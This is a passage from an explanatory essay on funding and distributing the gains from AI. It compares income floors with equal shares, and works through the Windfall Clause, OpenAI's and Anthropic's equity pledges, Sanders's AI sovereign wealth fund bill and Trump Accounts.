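None of this arithmetic concerns wealth. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models households whose investments earn persistently different returns, so only some grow rich. With no redistribution, the Gini coefficient for wealth settled at about 0.63. An income tax that paid for a universal basic income left it close to that level, whereas a wealth tax cut it to about 0.15. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions about saving and returns, but the difference makes sense because a payment raises a household's income without adding to its wealth if the household spends it each year.

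### Keeping a floor up with growth

A floor of $15,000 is 25% of a mean income of $60,000. If mean income grows by 10% a year after inflation, it reaches about $155,600 after ten years. A floor that has only kept up with prices still buys as much as before, but it is then 9.6% of mean income. Whether the people living on it have lost anything depends on whether sufficientarians or egalitarians are right, and on whether the things they need, such as housing, have risen in price more than other goods.

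The US government originally set the official poverty line at three times the cost of a minimal food budget in the early 1960s, because families then spent about a third of their income on food. Since then it has raised the line only for inflation. The Census Bureau also publishes the Supplemental Poverty Measure, which is based on what families currently spend on food, clothing, shelter, utilities, telephone and internet. The bureau takes 83% of the median amount and multiplies it by 1.2 to cover other needs. Before adjustments for family size and local housing costs, the result is almost exactly the median spending on those basics.

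In 2025 the official poverty rate fell to 10.2%, the lowest since records began in 1959, while the supplemental rate stayed at 13.1%. Indexation alone does not explain the difference. According to the Congressional Research Service, the supplemental measure also subtracts work and medical expenses, and higher work expenses offset part of what people gained by working more in 2025.

A floor indexed to prices falls behind median income at an uneven rate. Median household income rose 2.6% after inflation in 2025, to $87,460, according to *U.S. Median Household Income Hits Record $87,460 as Child Poverty Falls* (2026), so a price-indexed floor would have fallen behind the median by about that much in one year. But the 2024 median was not statistically different from the 2019 median, so over those five years the floor would have fallen behind by almost nothing.

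Tying the floor to median income solves this problem as long as growth reaches the middle. In an AI boom it might not. Suppose wages make up $36,000 of the mean income of $60,000 and capital income makes up the other $24,000. Wages, and with them the median income, grow by 2% a year, while total income grows by 10%. Capital income then has to grow by nearly 17% a year. After ten years, a floor that began at $15,000 looks like this:

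| Floor indexed to | Floor after ten years | Share of mean income |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | $15,000 | 9.6% |
| Median income | $18,300 | 12% |
| Capital income | $69,800 | 45% |

If wages fell outright, the median-indexed floor would fall too, just when more people needed it. A government could avoid this by promising the higher of the price-indexed and median-indexed amounts.

Growiec and colleagues favour a basic income that rises with capital income, funded by a tax on capital. Of the three indexes, only this one would pass most of the gains from an AI boom on to recipients, but it is also by far the most expensive. At the start of this example, paying everyone $15,000 would take 62.5% of all capital income. After ten years, a price-indexed payment would take only 13%, while the capital-indexed payment would still take 62.5%, before the government taxed any of it back.

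Capital income can also drop sharply. A payment that falls whenever capital income does works like an equal share, even if lawmakers call it a guarantee. A government that wants both security and a stake in the boom needs a minimum payment that always at least keeps up with prices, plus a separate payment that can go down.

### Who bears the risk

If the fund loses 30% of its value, a 5% payout falls from $350 billion to $245 billion, and the equal share drops to about $725. Households bear that loss, as in the village, whereas under a floor the government has to make up any shortfall.

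The fund is most likely to fall short when poverty rises in the same year. The official poverty rate reached 15.1% in 2010, after the financial crisis. If poverty rose to that level again and the typical gap between poor people's incomes and the poverty line stayed the same, a floor at that line would cost about $280 billion instead of $190 billion. If the fund paid out only $245 billion, the government would have to find another $35 billion through taxes, borrowing or sales of the fund's assets.

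If AI replaced a great many workers, a fund that owned AI companies would partly insure the floor, because its payout would rise along with the poverty gap. The danger is a crash in AI shares that also causes a recession, because the fund would then shrink as people lost their jobs.

In Wossnig's simulations, governments with adequate tax revenue stayed solvent, and some built up a public equity fund from their surpluses. A government that promised a universal income on too small a tax base fell into runaway debt, with interest adding to the debt faster than the economy grew. Whether a government stayed solvent did not depend on the form of ownership. In practice, the risk is that a government sets the guarantee in a good year and assumes the fund will always pay out that much.

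### Floor first, then equal shares

A combined rule can divide the risk between the government and households. Suppose the law requires the government to pay for the floor first, then put half of what remains into a reserve until the reserve holds $200 billion, and share the rest equally. In years when the fund can't cover the floor, the government draws on the reserve.

Here is how that might go over two good years, two bad ones and a partial recovery, if the reserve earns no interest and the population stays at 338.1 million. Amounts are in billions of dollars, except payments per person.

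| Year | Fund pays out | Cost of floor | Reserve at year's end | Equal share per person | Equal share if there were no floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350 | 190 | 80 | $237 | $1,035 |
| 2 | 370 | 190 | 170 | $266 | $1,094 |
| 3 | 240 | 260 | 150 | $0 | $710 |
| 4 | 230 | 280 | 100 | $0 | $680 |
| 5 | 300 | 240 | 130 | $89 | $887 |

In years 3 and 4 the fund falls $70 billion short of the floor's cost, and the reserve covers the full shortfall. People in poverty stay at the poverty line throughout. Everyone else gives up most of their payment in good years and receives nothing in bad ones.

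The reserve only postpones the problem. Two more years like the fourth would have emptied it by the end of year 6, and the government would again have to find money elsewhere or lower the floor. A larger reserve would last longer but would mean smaller equal shares in the meantime. The law also has to specify what happens when the reserve is empty, since otherwise the floor would be open to debate at that point and not really guaranteed.

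The right size for each part depends on what AI does to employment, which nobody knows. *Resilient by Design* (Marinescu, 2025) proposes two programmes that a government could set up now and expand separately. AI Adjustment Insurance would give workers who lose their jobs to AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. The Digital Dividend would be a small cash payment to everyone, financed by taxing the digital sector. If jobs became permanently scarce, the government could raise the dividend towards an income guarantee.

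Wage insurance pays part of the difference when somebody takes a lower-paid job. If it covered half, a person who went from $60,000 to $45,000 would receive $7,500 a year for a limited period. Because it protects people against a fall in their wages, it pays more to a displaced accountant than to a displaced cleaner and nothing to somebody who has never had a job. A country that wanted a floor in the sense used so far would still have to add one.

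In an interview with the newsletter empiricrafting, Marinescu bases the insurance on Trade Adjustment Assistance, the American programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition. Congress capped its budget, and few of the affected workers received help. Marinescu cites research showing that those who did get wage insurance returned to work sooner and that their taxes repaid the subsidy over time. Seth Benzell, one of the interviewers, objected that a small programme can succeed partly because its members aren't all competing for the same vacancies. Marinescu agreed that competition for jobs would increase, and added that job-search assistance stops working when too many people in one labour market receive it.

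Officials would have to decide which layoffs AI caused. Marinescu suggests checking whether the occupation is highly exposed to AI and whether the employer has recently bought AI software, and accepts that officials would sometimes get it wrong. A universal payment doesn't require that decision. It also reaches people whom much of the American safety net excludes, because able-bodied adults generally have to work or look for work to qualify even for food stamps.

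The main weakness is the step from a small dividend to a large one. Marinescu wants the programmes in place early because legislation is slow, but raising the Digital Dividend in a crisis could require the same kind of slow decision. A rule that raised it automatically, say when the share of adults in work stayed below a set level for two years, would help. The larger dividend would also need a source of money that grows under those conditions, and a tax on digital sales might or might not do so.

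### How capable AI would have to be

The fund's $350 billion payout is far less than a full basic income would cost. *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (Nayebi, 2025) uses a figure of about $3.1 trillion, or 11% of GDP, for the cost of giving every American adult $12,000 a year. That is almost nine times the fund's payout, and covering it at a 5% payout rate would take a $62 trillion fund. Much of the difference between this cost and the $190 billion poverty gap arises because the $3.1 trillion is the cost before the government taxes anything back.

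Nayebi asks how productive AI would have to become for the public's share of its profits to cover this payment without new taxes. The model fixes the share of tasks that machines can do at 42% and assumes that no new kinds of job appear. As AI improves, it becomes more productive at those tasks and a larger part of GDP goes to the owners of capital. The payment is affordable when

public share × (1 − operating costs) × capital's share of GDP ≥ cost of the payment as a share of GDP.

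The required capability, measured as a multiple of the productivity of automation before AI, is then

γ* = [b / (Θ(1 − c)k)]^σ

Here b is the payment's share of GDP, Θ is the public share of AI profits, c is the fraction lost to operating costs and k is capital's share of GDP before AI improves anything. The exponent σ measures how easily the economy can substitute some tasks for others. Nayebi sets b at 0.11, Θ at 0.145 (roughly what American companies pay in federal tax on their profits) and σ at 0.66. The other parameters imply a k of about 0.14. If operating costs are half of income, γ* is 4.8, and with slightly higher costs it is between 5 and 6. Nayebi estimates that AI could reach this level in 2028 if its capability doubles every year, or in 2052 if it doubles every ten years.

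This headline result can't be right as it stands. If the public receives 14.5% of capital income and costs take half of that, it keeps 7.25%. Even if all of GDP went to capital, the public would have only 7.25% of GDP to spend, and the payment costs 11%. To reach 11%, capital income would have to be 152% of GDP. The formula still gives an answer because it doesn't cap capital's share at 100%. The dates have the same fault, since Nayebi derives them from the same threshold.

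Nayebi also considers raising the public share from 14.5% to a third, which would make the plan possible by lowering the threshold to about 3. The public would then keep a sixth of capital income after costs, and capital would have to receive 66% of GDP, a drastic but possible change from today's economy. Better AI can't substitute for a larger public claim on the profits, because with costs this high, no level of capability would be enough at the current tax rate.

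Nayebi finds that a monopoly or a small group of firms would make a basic income affordable sooner than strong competition would, because they would earn larger profits. But this assumes the government captures all the extra profit. Otherwise customers would pay higher prices and most of the gain would go to the firms' owners.

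## Company pledges to give away extreme profits

Companies could give the public a share of AI profits without a tax by pledging part of the money in advance, before anyone knows which of them will earn it. The best-known plan of this kind is in *The Windfall Clause*, a 2020 report by O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues from Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. A firm that signed the clause would be bound by contract to donate a share of its profits, and that share would rise as its profits grew. O'Keefe and colleagues use 1% of gross world product as a rough threshold for a windfall, and they found no company in history that had earned that much.

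### How much a firm would owe

One illustrative formula for such a pledge works like income tax brackets. A firm gives away none of its pre-tax profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% of those between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything higher.

Suppose a firm's profits equal 2% of gross world product. It owes nothing on the first 0.1%. On the next 0.9% it owes 1%, which is 0.009% of gross world product, and on the last 1% it owes 20%, which is 0.2%. The total is 0.209% of gross world product, or about a tenth of the firm's profits.

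With world output at roughly $120 trillion and a population of about 8.3 billion, the formula gives these amounts:

| Profits as a share of gross world product | Yearly profits | Payment | Payment as a share of profits | Payment per person worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $120 billion | $0 | 0% | $0 |
| 1% | $1.2 trillion | $11 billion | 0.9% | $1.30 |
| 2% | $2.4 trillion | $251 billion | 10.5% | $30 |
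| 5% | $6 trillion | $971 billion | 16.2% | $117 |
| 10% | $12 trillion | $2.2 trillion | 18.1% | $262 |

The higher rates apply only to the profits within each bracket, so a firm always keeps part of the next dollar it earns. Just above the 1% mark, it keeps 80 cents. If it instead owed 20% of all its profits once it passed that mark, its payment would jump from $11 billion to $240 billion. It would then have to raise profits by almost a quarter to keep as much as before, so it would have a strong incentive to keep its reported profits below the mark.

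A company would also owe taxes on top of its donations. American law limits a company's charitable deduction to 10% of taxable income, and a firm earning 2% of gross world product would already be giving slightly more than that. Even if it had to pay the 21% federal tax on the money it gave away, it would keep 59 cents of each additional dollar of profit in the third bracket and 29 cents in the highest.

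### What the payment would buy

An equal share of $251 billion is about $30 a year for each person in the world, or 8 cents a day. That would raise the income of someone living on $3 a day, the World Bank's extreme poverty line, by less than a tenth, even allowing for lower prices in poor countries.

The same money would do far more as a floor. In 2025 Roshni Sahoo, Joshua Blumenstock, Paul Niehaus and colleagues estimated that targeted cash transfers could come close to ending extreme poverty for about 0.3% of world output a year, now some $360 billion. This is several times the poverty gap, because officials can't observe exactly who is poor, so some of the money goes to people above the poverty line. The firm's payment would cover about 70% of the cost. The payment from a firm with profits of around 2.5% of gross world product would cover all of it.

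Growth would make the floor easier to afford, because the clause ties payments to the size of the world economy, while the cost of lifting people to a fixed poverty line does not rise with world output. If AI doubled world output and the firm still earned 2% of it, the payment would be $502 billion. That would cover the transfers and leave about $140 billion, or $17 a person.

### Three ways to distribute it

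O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three bodies that could receive the money. The first, a Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund, would employ experts in fields such as public health and economics to find the projects that improve welfare most per dollar. Several managers would have to approve each grant, and an outside party could have a contractual right to sue them for misusing the money.

The second sketch is a Windfall Trust, which would make all living people (or perhaps all adults) equal beneficiaries. Trustees could pay the money out or invest it for people born later. The third is an AI for Good Fund, in which an oversight body would finance teams using AI to advance the United Nations' development goals in areas such as health and infrastructure.

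Only the Windfall Trust is an equal-share scheme, and none of the three guarantees a floor. The wellbeing fund would probably spend most of its money in very poor countries, but a poor family there couldn't demand a minimum income from it. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the charity evaluator GiveWell, which found that malaria prevention and deworming did more good per dollar than cash. A fund that followed this advice might save many lives but leave the people it helped below the poverty line. The AI for Good Fund would mostly provide services and technology.

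The report considers but does not settle whether each country should receive the same amount, whether the money should be divided by population, and whether poorer countries should get more or get it sooner. Splitting $251 billion equally among the 193 member states of the United Nations would give each $1.3 billion, or about 90 cents per person in India and more than $100,000 per person in Tuvalu.

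### A global dividend that starts as a floor

An organisation called the Windfall Trust has since taken up the idea. In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova, one of the trust's founding researchers, proposes a global dividend paid from something like a sovereign wealth fund for the whole world. Yelizarova argues from common inheritance, which would normally lead to equal shares, but would begin with the poorest communities and gradually raise an income floor, because there won't be enough money at first to pay everyone.

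This is a sensible order, but it doesn't settle what the trust should do once the floor covers everybody's basic needs. The trust could keep raising the floor or start paying people equally. Yelizarova does want legally enforceable claims, and mentions the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians as a model. Its members receive $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue, and tribal law protects the payments.

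Some evidence suggests that people combine the two ideas in the same way. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* describes a survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries, run with the Windfall Trust. The most popular reason for sharing AI's benefits, chosen by 46%, was that AI is built on shared human knowledge. Yet 55% said that a fund with a limited budget should give more to fewer people in real need instead of spreading the money thinly, and 64% would start with the poorest regions even if AI hadn't caused their poverty. The respondents were internet users and two-thirds were under 35, so the results don't represent world opinion. The answers about a limited budget also don't show what people would want from an abundant fund.

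When asked how a global fund should deliver help, 67% of respondents chose cash sent directly to people. But when asked what their own community would need if AI automated many jobs, 57% wanted free public services and only 10% wanted cash. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want services but don't trust governments to provide them. This is consistent with another result, that corruption was the most common worry about such a fund.

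Yelizarova doubts that the original Windfall Clause could finance a dividend, because firms can delay reaching the threshold by shifting, hiding or reinvesting profits. The essay's alternatives include taxes that governments would pass on to an international fund, and a rule that companies replacing much of their workforce must contribute in order to keep using advanced AI. These would also need cooperation, from governments for the taxes and from competing AI firms for the rule.

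### Why a firm might sign

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the promise costs little when a firm makes it. They imagine a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If it did, it would owe about $488 billion a year under the formula. Discounting that by 10% a year and allowing for the 99% chance of owing nothing brings the cost in 2019 down to about $650 million. In return, the firm could hope for easier recruitment, goodwill from customers and less political pressure to tax or seize its profits.

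Delay is dangerous because, by the same calculation, the promise would cost about $340 billion if the chance were 20% and the profits only ten years away. Delay might also make the promise harder to defend in court. O'Keefe and colleagues think directors of a company registered in Delaware could lawfully sign because judges would look at the expected cost on the day of signing, just as they would judge stock options by their value when granted. This defence would be much weaker for a board that already had a windfall in sight.

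Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, found another reason to sign a clause: it could make a race between AI firms less dangerous. In their model, taken from earlier work by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, safety slows a firm down, so each firm's score is its capability minus the safety level it chooses. The highest score wins. The winner's safety level, from 0 to 1, is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing. If the leader is ahead by Δ, and e measures how bad a rival's victory would be compared with disaster, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

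With a lead of 0.2 and an e of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, so disaster has a 60% chance. Suppose all the firms pledge 68% of the prize to good causes, and each values a donated dollar as much as 70 cents in its own pocket. Losing is then less bad, because the winner keeps only about a third of the prize and the rest goes to causes the loser values too. The leader can then choose full safety. It is certain to win, and its share and its donation are together worth about 0.8 of the prize to it. Without the clause it had a 40% chance of the whole prize, so it does better by signing.

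Bova and colleagues find that when two firms sign before knowing who is ahead, pledging the entire prize can be rational if they value a donated dollar at 60 cents or more. Signing becomes more attractive with more competitors, because the race is more dangerous. Bova and colleagues suggest a clause that takes effect only if every competitor joins, so that no firm is bound alone.

This result holds only if firms value the donations and the pledges are very large. A firm that placed no value on the donations would lose money by signing and would race as recklessly as before. Under the illustrative brackets, a firm earning 2% of gross world product gives up only about a tenth of its profits, and a pledge that size would raise the leader's safety level in this example only from 0.40 to 0.43.

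Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, also recommends windfall clauses to slow a race, but in Tan's model the winner shares the prize with its rival. Suppose deploying the technology costs 1, a catastrophe would cost each of two players 10, and deployment has an 80% chance of being safe. For the players to wait until deployment is worthwhile for them jointly, the loser must receive 40% of the prize. Paying a rival works well because it makes winning less valuable and losing less bad. If the players care only about their own payoffs, giving money to the public only makes winning less valuable, so by Tan's formulas the winner would have to give the public 80% to slow the race as much.

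### What companies have promised so far

No AI company is known to have signed the Windfall Clause. Valenti tries to revive it in a forum post, *The Intelligence Dividend*, and says the clause "has mostly sat on the shelf".

OpenAI had a similar arrangement before the report appeared. From 2019 it capped what its investors could earn. Those in the first round could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. Fortune (2025) reported in May that OpenAI planned to remove the cap, and it did so in its restructuring that October, as eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control* confirms.

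All shareholders now own the same ordinary stock. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the nonprofit's holding at 26%, worth about $130 billion at the time, compared with roughly 27% for Microsoft and 47% for employees and other investors. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, will receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

Taylor (2025), writing as chair of OpenAI's board in *Built to benefit everyone*, says the change gives the Foundation a direct path to major resources before artificial general intelligence arrives, whereas the old cap would have paid out only after investors had made fortunes. But the cap was much stronger in the extreme case that the Windfall Clause addresses. If a first-round stake of $10 million grew to $3 billion, the nonprofit would have received $2 billion of it under the cap, but the investor can now keep it all.

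Investors had a good deal of leverage over OpenAI. According to eWeek, SoftBank could have cut a $30 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured. O'Keefe and colleagues had worried that capital would move to firms that hadn't signed a pledge. They suggested giving charities shares instead of cash, and letting new investors buy preferred stock with a prior claim on the profits. That would keep a signatory competitive, but the public would be paid after the newest investors.

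Other parts of OpenAI's new structure are harder to undo. Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the original plan, reports in its *November update* that the attorneys general required most of the improvements to that plan, so OpenAI would risk legal action by dropping them.

Anthropic promised stock instead of a part of future profits. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company said it would commit 5% of its stock to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. Investors had valued Anthropic at close to $1 trillion earlier in the year, so the stake could be worth up to $50 billion. Paying out 5% of that each year would give every person in the world about 30 cents. Anthropic has said the fund might make larger donations to nonprofits or pay money to "specific populations", so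 it could provide a guaranteed floor for some group, or neither a floor nor equal shares.

If a fixed stake of 5% of a company's shares brings in 5% of its profits, it yields more than the Windfall Clause until profits reach about 1.3% of gross world product, or $1.5 trillion a year. Above that the clause yields more, and at 2% of gross world product it yields about twice as much. Google kept a promise similar to Anthropic's. Before it first sold shares to the public in 2004, it said it would give about 1% of its equity and profits to a foundation, and it did so the next year.

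AI companies have a mixed record of keeping less expensive promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on the safety commitments they made to the American government in 2023, and the scores ranged from 13.3% to 83.3%. The Windfall Clause would be a contract, which those commitments were not, but it could also cost a company hundreds of billions of dollars to honor.

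### Enforcing the promise

O'Keefe and colleagues expected firms to look for loopholes. A company might move its profits to a subsidiary that hadn't signed, so O'Keefe and colleagues would count the profits of the whole corporate group. It might pay the money to shareholders first, but if the clause is legally binding, company law doesn't allow a firm to pay dividends out of money it owes to others. It might sell its AI to a firm outside the agreement, but the sale price would count as profit, and shareholders would gain only if the buyer paid more than the AI was worth to the seller.

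These replies deal better with moving profits than with postponing them. A firm that spends nearly everything it earns on research and expansion can become very powerful while reporting modest profits. O'Keefe and colleagues consider basing payments on a company's market value, which managers can't hold down without angering shareholders. But the firm might then owe a payment in a year when it made no profit.

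They also admit that a firm rich enough to owe large sums would be among the most powerful organisations in the world, and could bribe officials or outlast its opponents in court. They suggest choosing a jurisdiction with strong courts, making the firm pay the other side's legal fees, and giving the recipients access to any AI that would help the firm win a lawsuit. These measures would do little against a company that could ignore a court's judgment. Bova and colleagues show that firms would rarely want to leave the agreement during a race, but a firm that has won no longer needs its rivals to be careful.

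Shareholders are a smaller threat. Under Delaware law they would normally have about three years from signing to challenge the clause, and O'Keefe and colleagues think a court would be reluctant to take money from innocent recipients. The parties to a promise may also agree to change it, as OpenAI's cap suggests, so a clause needs someone outside the firm who can block changes. The Windfall Trust design helps because its beneficiaries could sue the trustees, though several billion people would need someone to represent them.

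### Who should decide

A more basic objection is that elected governments should tax the windfall and decide how to spend it. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that taxation is often more legitimate and may be easier to enforce. They defend the clause mainly by arguing that a global tax isn't currently politically feasible and that a national one would mostly help the citizens of countries that are already rich. If the United States taxed away the $251 billion and shared it equally among its own residents, each would receive about $740, and people elsewhere would get nothing.

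A company that gives money to the whole world also chooses who will manage it and on what terms. O'Keefe and colleagues propose electing some of the decision-makers or giving international organisations a say. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 69% wanted a large representative council once a fund reached global scale, although more of them would choose its members for expertise than by election. Either arrangement would give people some control over the donations but not over the AI, which would stay in private hands. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the question of who should control the AI for others to address.

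"The Windfall Clause" presents its proposed pledge as an addition to taxation, not a replacement, and tentatively suggests that a well-designed global tax should supersede it. Trammell and Ho are more doubtful about arrangements that rest on generosity alone. Rich owners might keep giving because they expect it of one another, but they could also renegotiate among themselves, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on such an arrangement.

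## National funds that own shares in AI companies

A government that owned part of an AI company would receive money whenever the company paid its shareholders, so the income would not depend on the other owners choosing to donate. The government could hold its shares in a sovereign wealth fund and hand out some of the income each year. It could buy the shares, accept them as a gift, trade something for them, or collect them as a tax.

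Governments already buy shares in technology firms. *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Singapore's state funds have increased their holdings in AI-related companies since 2023. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimates that the US government has stakes in 20 private companies. But shares bought at the market price add little to what the public already has. Suppose the United States borrowed $7 trillion at 4% to buy shares and paid out 5% of their value a year. The payout would be $350 billion, but $280 billion of that would go to interest, leaving about $207 per person. To pay out much more than that, the government has to get the shares for less than they are worth.

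Sam Altman's 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything" proposed an American Equity Fund, financed by a yearly tax of 2.5% on the market value of large companies, payable in shares, and on the value of private land, payable in cash. The plan, which never went further than the essay, would give each adult citizen a yearly payment in cash and shares. Altman thought this payment could reach about $13,500 within a decade. If nobody sold their shares, the public would own roughly 22% of each company after ten years and half after about 27. Altman also wanted a constitutional amendment to limit the tax rate, because voters might otherwise keep raising it to increase their payments.

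### Taking half the stock

Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026, would impose a tax that takes half of each covered company at once. It covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, advanced robotics or large AI models. A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off its AI operations, and the tax would then apply only to those.

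A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 and give them to the fund. Existing owners would keep their shares, and the company wouldn't spend any cash. But if the business was worth $10 billion before and after, the original owners' holding would fall from $10 billion to $5 billion. The fund would receive half of every class of share, so founders couldn't keep control through shares with extra votes.

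Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but it would apply again whenever a company issued more shares. Suppose the fund owns half of a company worth $100 billion, and the company wants to raise $10 billion from new investors. The company must also give the fund as many new shares as it sells. It is then worth $110 billion, of which the new investors own $10 billion and the fund $55 billion. The earlier private owners are left with $45 billion, $5 billion less than before. The rule also covers shares that employees receive as pay, even when the company promised them before the tax began. Companies would have a strong reason to borrow instead of selling shares.

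Seven commissioners would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would appoint them, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to the same party. The commissioners would also choose the fund's representatives on company boards. These representatives would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of profits.

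With exactly half the votes, the commission could block a decision but couldn't pass one that all the other owners opposed. Sanders wants this power as much as the money. The two aims can conflict, because a vote to prevent layoffs might save wages but reduce the payment everyone receives.

### From shares to payments

The payment of just over $1,000 a year worked out earlier is also the starting figure in Sen. Bernie Sanders's office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. (The headline of Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) has the wrong period.)

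The $7 trillion estimate depends on taxing much more than the best-known AI developers. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) values OpenAI at $850 billion, and *Billionaires are giving your kid stock. Should you say thank you?* (Brady, 2026) gives a $2 trillion valuation for Anthropic's stock market listing. Half of each company would be worth about $1.4 trillion in total, and a 5% payout would be roughly $210 per person. Most of the promised money would have to come from other companies, such as chipmakers and owners of data centres.

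A share can rise in value without producing any cash. Sanders told reporters that the payments would come from company dividends, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), and he acknowledged that many AI firms don't yet make a profit. For the fund to collect $350 billion on half the shares, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends, more than the roughly $630 billion that all the companies in the S&P 500 index paid in 2024. If AI companies paid 1% of their value in dividends instead of 5%, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $207 per person.

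The fund could fill the gap by selling some shares each year, but the bill bars any distribution that would require a sale. Roll Call describes this as a ban on selling. The restriction would preserve the public's stake but make payments smaller in the early years. If companies bought back their own stock instead of paying dividends, the fund would own a larger share of each company but receive no cash unless it sold shares.

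Congress would still have to pass a law each year, or a permanent one, to release the money. The bill authorises spending up to 5% of the fund's average value over the year, minus running costs, but gives no individual a right to a payment. The money would be for direct payments to "the American people" and for "a decent and dignified standard of living" for everyone in the country. Congress would decide how to divide it and who would qualify.

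In his article on the bill, Sanders proposes starting with direct payments and turning to health care, education and housing as the fund grows. The scheme would therefore begin as an equal share and later become a floor, though the legal text doesn't specify this order. Limited funds would suggest providing the floor first. By the estimate given earlier, bringing every American up to the poverty line would cost about $190 billion, so the fund could finance a basic floor in its first year if the promised cash arrived.

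Paying for everyone's health care and housing would take far more money than the fund is projected to pay out. Americans spent about $5.3 trillion on health care alone in 2024, roughly 15 times as much. Once everyone has received $1,000, Congress can move that money into services only by cutting a popular payment. Sanders would need either the fund to grow a great deal or Congress to set the split between payments and services from the start.

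Roll Call said in June that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. It has not become law, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### Smaller stakes offered by companies

OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) on April 6, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). Among other proposals, it calls for a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth", as quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. AI companies would help finance the fund, which would invest in both AI firms and businesses that use AI. Citizens could receive the returns directly.

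A direct return for every citizen is closer to an equal share than to a floor. The plan leaves open how much AI companies would contribute, which matters more than the name. In July, The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reported early talks on a public ownership deal. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reported that OpenAI had suggested donating 1% to 5% of its equity without using taxpayers' money.

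At a valuation of $850 billion, 5% of OpenAI would be worth $42.5 billion. Paying out 5% of that each year would give each American about $6 a year. Even if other leading companies made similar donations, the payments would stay small unless the companies' value grew enormously. A donation would at least avoid a court case over whether the government can take the shares.

President Trump has also said that AI companies could give "pieces" of themselves to the public, making Americans partners in the industry. Stan noted in June that no legal mechanism existed for this. As of December 2026, OpenAI and the government were not known to have reached an agreement.

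Sanders points out that Anthropic included "national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in A.I." among its published policy options. Anthropic suggested them for cases in which AI disrupts work unusually fast. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that a permanent fall in the demand for labour would probably require long-term income support for a large part of the workforce. His options included universal capital accounts and a universal basic income financed by taxes on relevant companies or capital gains. Taxes could pay for a guaranteed floor without making the government a shareholder.

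Brady notes that Anthropic's own 5% fund is a limited liability company, not a charity, so Anthropic's leaders can choose how to use the money. Sorace, Nitzberg and Kazin (2026) report in *Anthropic silent on whether it will distribute shares to Americans* that when Elon Musk urged Anthropic to give shares to the public, the company did not say whether Americans would receive any directly.

### Accounts instead of a common fund

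Brad Gerstner, a technology investor, has promoted individual investment accounts for children. The US government opened these accounts, called Trump Accounts, on July 4, 2026. It puts $1,000 into an account for each eligible child born from 2025 to 2028, and parents, employers and others can add money. Fortune (2025) reported that every child with a Social Security number could have an account, invested in a fund that tracks the overall stock market.

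Because each child owns the money in their account, a future Congress would find it harder to spend that money on something else than to spend the balance of a common fund. The government also wouldn't need to vote on company business. But families can add up to $5,000 a year, which richer families can more easily afford, so equal grants at birth can lead to very unequal accounts. If investments return 6% a year after inflation, $1,000 alone becomes about $2,850 after 18 years. Adding $5,000 every year brings the total to roughly $157,000.

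At a Milken Institute panel in May 2026, one speaker promoted the accounts as a way to "raise the floor for everybody" (Milken Institute (2026)). The accounts give children without savings something to start with, but they don't guarantee a minimum income, and a parent who loses a job can't use the account to pay the rent.

Investor Brad Gerstner forecasts more than $100 billion in private commitments to Trump Accounts within a year (Bennett, 2026, *Corporate America backs Trump Accounts as investor Brad Gerstner predicts $100B*). Split equally among about 72 million American children, that would be about $1,400 each, enough to more than double the government's contribution for those who receive it. But the division would depend on the donors. In October Musk promised one share of SpaceX, then worth about $148, to every child in the country. *SpaceX No. 2 exec donates $320 million of stock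 to Trump Accounts* (Hoffman, 2026) reports that SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, instead planned to give shares to more than 2 million children, with an emphasis on lower-income families in Texas.

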